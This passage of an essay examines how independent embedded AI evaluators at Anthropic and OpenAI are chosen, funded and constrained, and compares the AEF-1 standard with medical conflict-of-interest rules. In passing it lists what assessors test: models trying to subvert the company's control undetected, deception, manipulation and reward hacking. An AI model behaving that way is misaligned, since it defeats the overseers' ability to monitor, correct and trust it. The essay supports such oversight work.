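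Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, has proposed a different standard for judging evaluators. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI companies, because their safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra says the world first needs much more concrete evidence, and evaluators should publish as much of it as they can instead of asking people to trust a verdict.

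Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could join the debate about standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust METR's honesty, but not its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

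The last benefit bears directly on independence. Friendship, gratitude and hopes of a job do harm mainly by biasing judgment calls, and readers can make those calls again if they have the evidence, but not if they have only a list of ties. Cotra gives METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example, telling careful readers of that report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine."

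The assessment METR published six weeks later, in November, falls well short of the ideal of openness on the evidence that mattered most, though Cotra had accepted that redactions would make perfect openness impossible. This is partly because of its subject. Cotra wants competitors to learn from one another's methods for training and monitoring models safely. Evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research is more dangerous to share, because competitors could use it to speed up their own.

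A second evaluator, whom Anthropic had not chosen, could still read the unredacted report under the same duty of secrecy and publish only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also agree to release the passages it had redacted after a fixed time, once competitors had little left to learn from them. METR's staff would then know, while writing, that other researchers would eventually check their judgments against the full record.

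## OpenAI's four assessors and the AEF-1 standard

OpenAI announced its four embedded evaluators on November 16, 2026, eleven days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research. The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes what happens inside AI models). Their tasks, terms and sources of income differ, so researchers can compare several arrangements at one company.

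The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, had already tried to define what independence requires. It published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 and an open letter about embedding in September 2026. OpenAI's terms fall short of the letter in several ways, and AEF-1 also has gaps.

### What each organization will examine

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI had said in September that it wanted outsiders to examine its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. The first assessments concentrate on training and on models that OpenAI's own staff use.

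| Assessor | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, probably, its monitoring systems | Two assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | A public report, and a full version for a board committee |
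| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim is the hardest to confirm because, in the first stage, Apollo gets access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged, but a successful attempt would probably be in the records they did not flag.

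METR has the most freedom of the four assessors. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI, the company it assesses. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. That work may well make the models safer, but a team that helps researchers debug a training run is in a poor position to judge the result independently.

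### Less access than Altman promised

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilot doesn't provide this. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, one of the assessors, states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

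Mowshowitz argues that the program deserves credit because OpenAI voluntarily picked four credible organizations to do valuable work, but that it also breaks Altman's pledge. He suspected that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, though he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots."

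Even Apollo's contact with staff is limited. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is not on the list and thinks a manager is hiding a problem therefore couldn't explain it until Apollo had told OpenAI about the contact, and many would keep quiet. Nuclear plant workers, by contrast, can take a safety complaint to the resident inspector.

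OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A cautious start is reasonable for a company letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the pilot falls short of the pledge, since Altman chose the standard when he made the pledge.

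### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can describe how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers still can't judge the missing evidence, which is also a weakness of METR's similar right at Anthropic.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor and misunderstanding, but conversations are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, which Apollo will find hardest to establish independently.

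Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a category that covers almost everything inside a company. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI decided not to release a model because it behaved badly, the public report could not cover that model, even though it is the one readers would most want to know about.

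The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Paul Christiano, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. If OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute about access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. This is a real protection, because people with authority over the company will know what the public version leaves out. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, whereas warnings from a drug trial's monitoring committee can be passed on to the FDA.

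OpenAI may also delay publication. Its September principles give developers time to fix what an assessor finds before the public hears about it. Security researchers routinely wait like this so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for delay is weaker when a finding is about how a model behaves or how the company made a decision, because publishing it gives attackers little help. Waiting could also delay the report until after a product launch, when its warning would be less useful.

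OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security risks. The screening gives OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse a critic, although any company would want to check who enters its offices. Transluce's promise to publish which access requests OpenAI declined would be more useful if it also covered rejected staff.

### Four sources of income

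Apollo makes the case for charging the company. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, and that evaluators therefore deserve fair pay. Until better mechanisms exist, Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate. It has four rules:

- It refuses fees that depend on the outcome.
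- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organization under evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Fair pay lets an evaluator hire experienced people and pay for thorough work. But banning fees that depend on the outcome isn't enough if the company can hire someone else next time, as Gujarat's old system showed. Apollo's independence therefore depends partly on how much of its income comes from each developer and whether it could afford to lose its largest client.

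According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies gave it nothing. OpenAI is paying only for the pilot's computing, equipment and workspace. As of November 2026, Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

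Employees of two companies that Transluce might evaluate gave it a combined 38% of its revenue. These donors have less control than a client, since they can't cancel a contract and may have no say in their employer's decisions. But many presumably own shares in their employer, so the Anthropic donors could profit if Transluce judged OpenAI harshly or Anthropic leniently. The percentages also don't show how many people gave the money. Transluce would have to cut staff if it lost one person who gave most of the 32%, but losing one of a hundred small donors would hardly matter.

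METR takes neither fees from frontier companies nor donations from their employees. Goodfire has the most complicated ties of the four. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still own part of it. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic could gain from findings that hurt OpenAI, while the hope of a future sale would give Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI. These opposing interests can't be relied on to cancel out. Goodfire's staff will also see how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI has its own reasons to ask what rights Anthropic's stake carries.

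### The Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter six days after Amodei's and Altman's pledges. More than 100 people initially signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and several leaders of Transluce, all in a personal capacity. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, covering independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

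The independence condition rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. It also bans rewards that depend on the findings. It permits an ordinary fee, so Apollo's business model passes. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire probably passes too if the stake is small and carries no control, but the letter gives no threshold for "owned".

OpenAI's terms are well below the letter's other demands.

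| The letter's demand | The terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, records and tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | For Apollo, a list of approved employees, and notice to OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board | For Transluce, direct contact with the board's safety committee, which also gets the full findings |
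| Time-limited redactions, only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | For Transluce, redaction of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter, but two months later their organization accepted less than it called for. They may have been right to accept, since refusing would have left OpenAI's alignment tests without this review, and Transluce has been open about the shortfall. But the decision also shows how little a voluntary standard can achieve when the company controls access and an evaluator's only alternative is to go without it.

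The condition on retaliation is unusual because most conflict rules restrict advisors rather than the companies they judge. Under the letter, companies must not punish evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, making discoveries or reaching unflattering conclusions. The letter calls for two safeguards.

An embedded evaluator works under a duty of confidentiality, so a company that dislikes a report could sue in retaliation, claiming that some detail in it was secret. Even a weak claim costs money to fight, and the threat could make evaluators cut more from their reports than confidentiality requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement between evaluator and company include a safe harbor, a promise of legal protection for evaluators who act within agreed limits.

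The other condition is funding that would continue after a bad report. The Forum doesn't specify the source, but an evaluator that depends on company fees could hardly meet this condition without reserves or a pooled fund. METR and Transluce are better placed because OpenAI doesn't pay them.

Neither safeguard stops a company from ending an assessor's access. A lawsuit is easy to recognize as retaliation, but a company that doesn't renew a pilot can blame a busy schedule or a change of priorities.

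### What AEF-1 requires

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that should become standard. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and Kalkar and colleagues credit it to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others. Stosz is Transluce's head of governance, and Foster works on policy at METR. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. So evaluators wrote the rules they apply to themselves. They know the work best, but they also had an interest in setting conditions their own organizations could meet.

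The standard combines general conditions with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. Three of its clauses deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that the *system provider*, the company under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions cover matters such as shareholdings and whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

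Transluce, METR and SecureBio have begun using AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. An evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can still comply with AEF-1 if the conflict falls short of control by the company and the report discloses it. Any requirement for recusal has to come from the evaluator's own policy.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The standard's most detailed critic is the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the Forum's twelve member organizations share funders and staff with the AI industry. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, so Bak-Coleman read it and published a second post on December 3 about what it misses.

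In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there. The charity that funds him belongs to an investor in the company. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited again if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts.

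#### Past work and future jobs

The employment question covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. Ordinary conflict policies cover a longer period. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what this leaves out. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to its official safety document for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. One of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was in talks about a job there, and METR answered "No" on its checklist about simultaneous employment.

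That answer was correct, and METR's disclosures in the same report mentioned the job talks. The general duty in Section 2.4 can therefore lead a conscientious evaluator to disclose a conflict that the specific question doesn't cover. But the failure to mention the former OpenAI employee shows that nobody should rely on the general duty. People are much more likely to report a tie if they are asked about it directly on a form.

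The three examples aren't equally serious. The studies of analysts and SEC lawyers found little difference between people who had come from industry and their colleagues, but analysts did inflate ratings for their future employers. So the most urgent addition is a question about talks over future jobs. The consultant's case raises a different problem, because someone who helped with a model's safety work may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

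#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 mentions only the company under evaluation, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each control the organization that assesses the other without breaching it. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, so Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if it followed the standard and Anthropic still held the shares.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording and careful to acknowledge that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's September letter partly closes the gap by ruling out ownership or governance by frontier companies in general. An evaluator controlled by a competitor would therefore fail the letter's test but pass Section 2.2. Extending Section 2.2 to competitors would make the two consistent.

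#### Relatives, friends and colleagues

AEF-1 addresses shares that a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent owns directly, but not shares owned by siblings, close friends or former colleagues. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover these people, but the evaluator decides which friendships are relevant.

METR's own policy has a better test. Under this test, staff write down the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This covers a sister or a housemate without listing every kind of relationship. However, staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and asking a few actual outsiders would be more reliable.

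Ties between evaluators matter too. Bak-Coleman's first post points out that a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding advisor at Transluce. There is nothing improper in that, but the Forum wants companies to embed several organizations so that their views can differ, and a second opinion is less useful when it comes from people with ties to the first evaluator.

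#### The hope of being invited back

Transluce's pilot is an example of access dependence. It ends in mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that would involve "broader and deeper" access. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing up its findings while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give Transluce next time.

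*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that access terms be written down, last several years and state how renewal works. With a three-year agreement, an evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year and still have two years of access. Long agreements also give evaluators more time to befriend company staff, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation to reduce that risk. An evaluation organization can follow both proposals by keeping its access for years while rotating the individuals it sends.

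AEF-1 could at least reveal the pressure by including questions about whether the evaluator is negotiating further access and when its current agreement ends. Transluce has volunteered both facts.

#### Donors with shares

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator doesn't have to disclose when one of its donors owns part of an AI company. The first post describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

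The post's map of connections doesn't show that any donor influenced a report, and Bak-Coleman describes it as incomplete. Some donors have also moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, which Bak-Coleman expected to be raised as a defense, but these donors may still want the stakes to rise in price for the charity's sake.

Transluce discloses more than this criticism implies, but its disclosures still miss some donors with a stake in frontier companies. Its policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. It would not count someone who left Anthropic with millions of dollars in shares and donated the following month, or an outside investor. The 38% is therefore a minimum for the proportion of Transluce's revenue that came from people with a stake in frontier companies, assuming the employees who donated it owned shares. As with METR, asking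 large donors what they own would help identify these stakes.

### One evaluator under two sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator who earns $200,000 a year joins a team assessing OpenAI. Two months earlier, the evaluator finished a $15,000 consulting job for OpenAI. The evaluator still advises Anthropic for $6,000 a year and is discussing a job at OpenAI that would begin after the report comes out.

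The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count recent ties as well as current ones, including ties to competitors. They treat a tie as significant if it supplies more than 5% of a person's income:

OpenAI: $15,000 / $200,000 = 7.5%

Anthropic: $6,000 / $200,000 = 3%

| Tie | AEF-1 | Cardiology associations' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recent consulting for OpenAI | The employment question gets a "no"; only the general duty to disclose applies | Relevant and significant: the person can't lead the group or vote on the sections it affects |
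| Current consulting for Anthropic | The employment question presumably gets a "yes", which the report discloses | Relevant, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI: no vote on the sections it affects |
| Talks about a later job at OpenAI | The employment question gets a "no"; only the general duty to disclose applies | Probably not covered, since the new tie begins after publication |

Under AEF-1, this person could lead the assessment and write its conclusions, as long as the report disclosed the ties and the organization's own policy allowed it. Transluce's policy might allow it. Transluce always recuses people who work for the developer under evaluation or have a significant financial interest in it, but this evaluator no longer works for OpenAI, and Anthropic isn't the developer under evaluation. Transluce could still choose to recuse the person or have a colleague check the work.

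The cardiology rules would let the evaluator explain and debate the evidence, but others would draw the conclusions. The rules also require at least 51% of members to have no relevant ties, so a team of six like Apollo's would need at least four such people.

The medical rule handles job talks no better than AEF-1 does, although job talks are the tie with the strongest evidence of bias. The FDA does better because its form requests the name of any prospective employer from committee members. An evaluation organization could add that question to its own form without waiting for the Forum to revise the standard.
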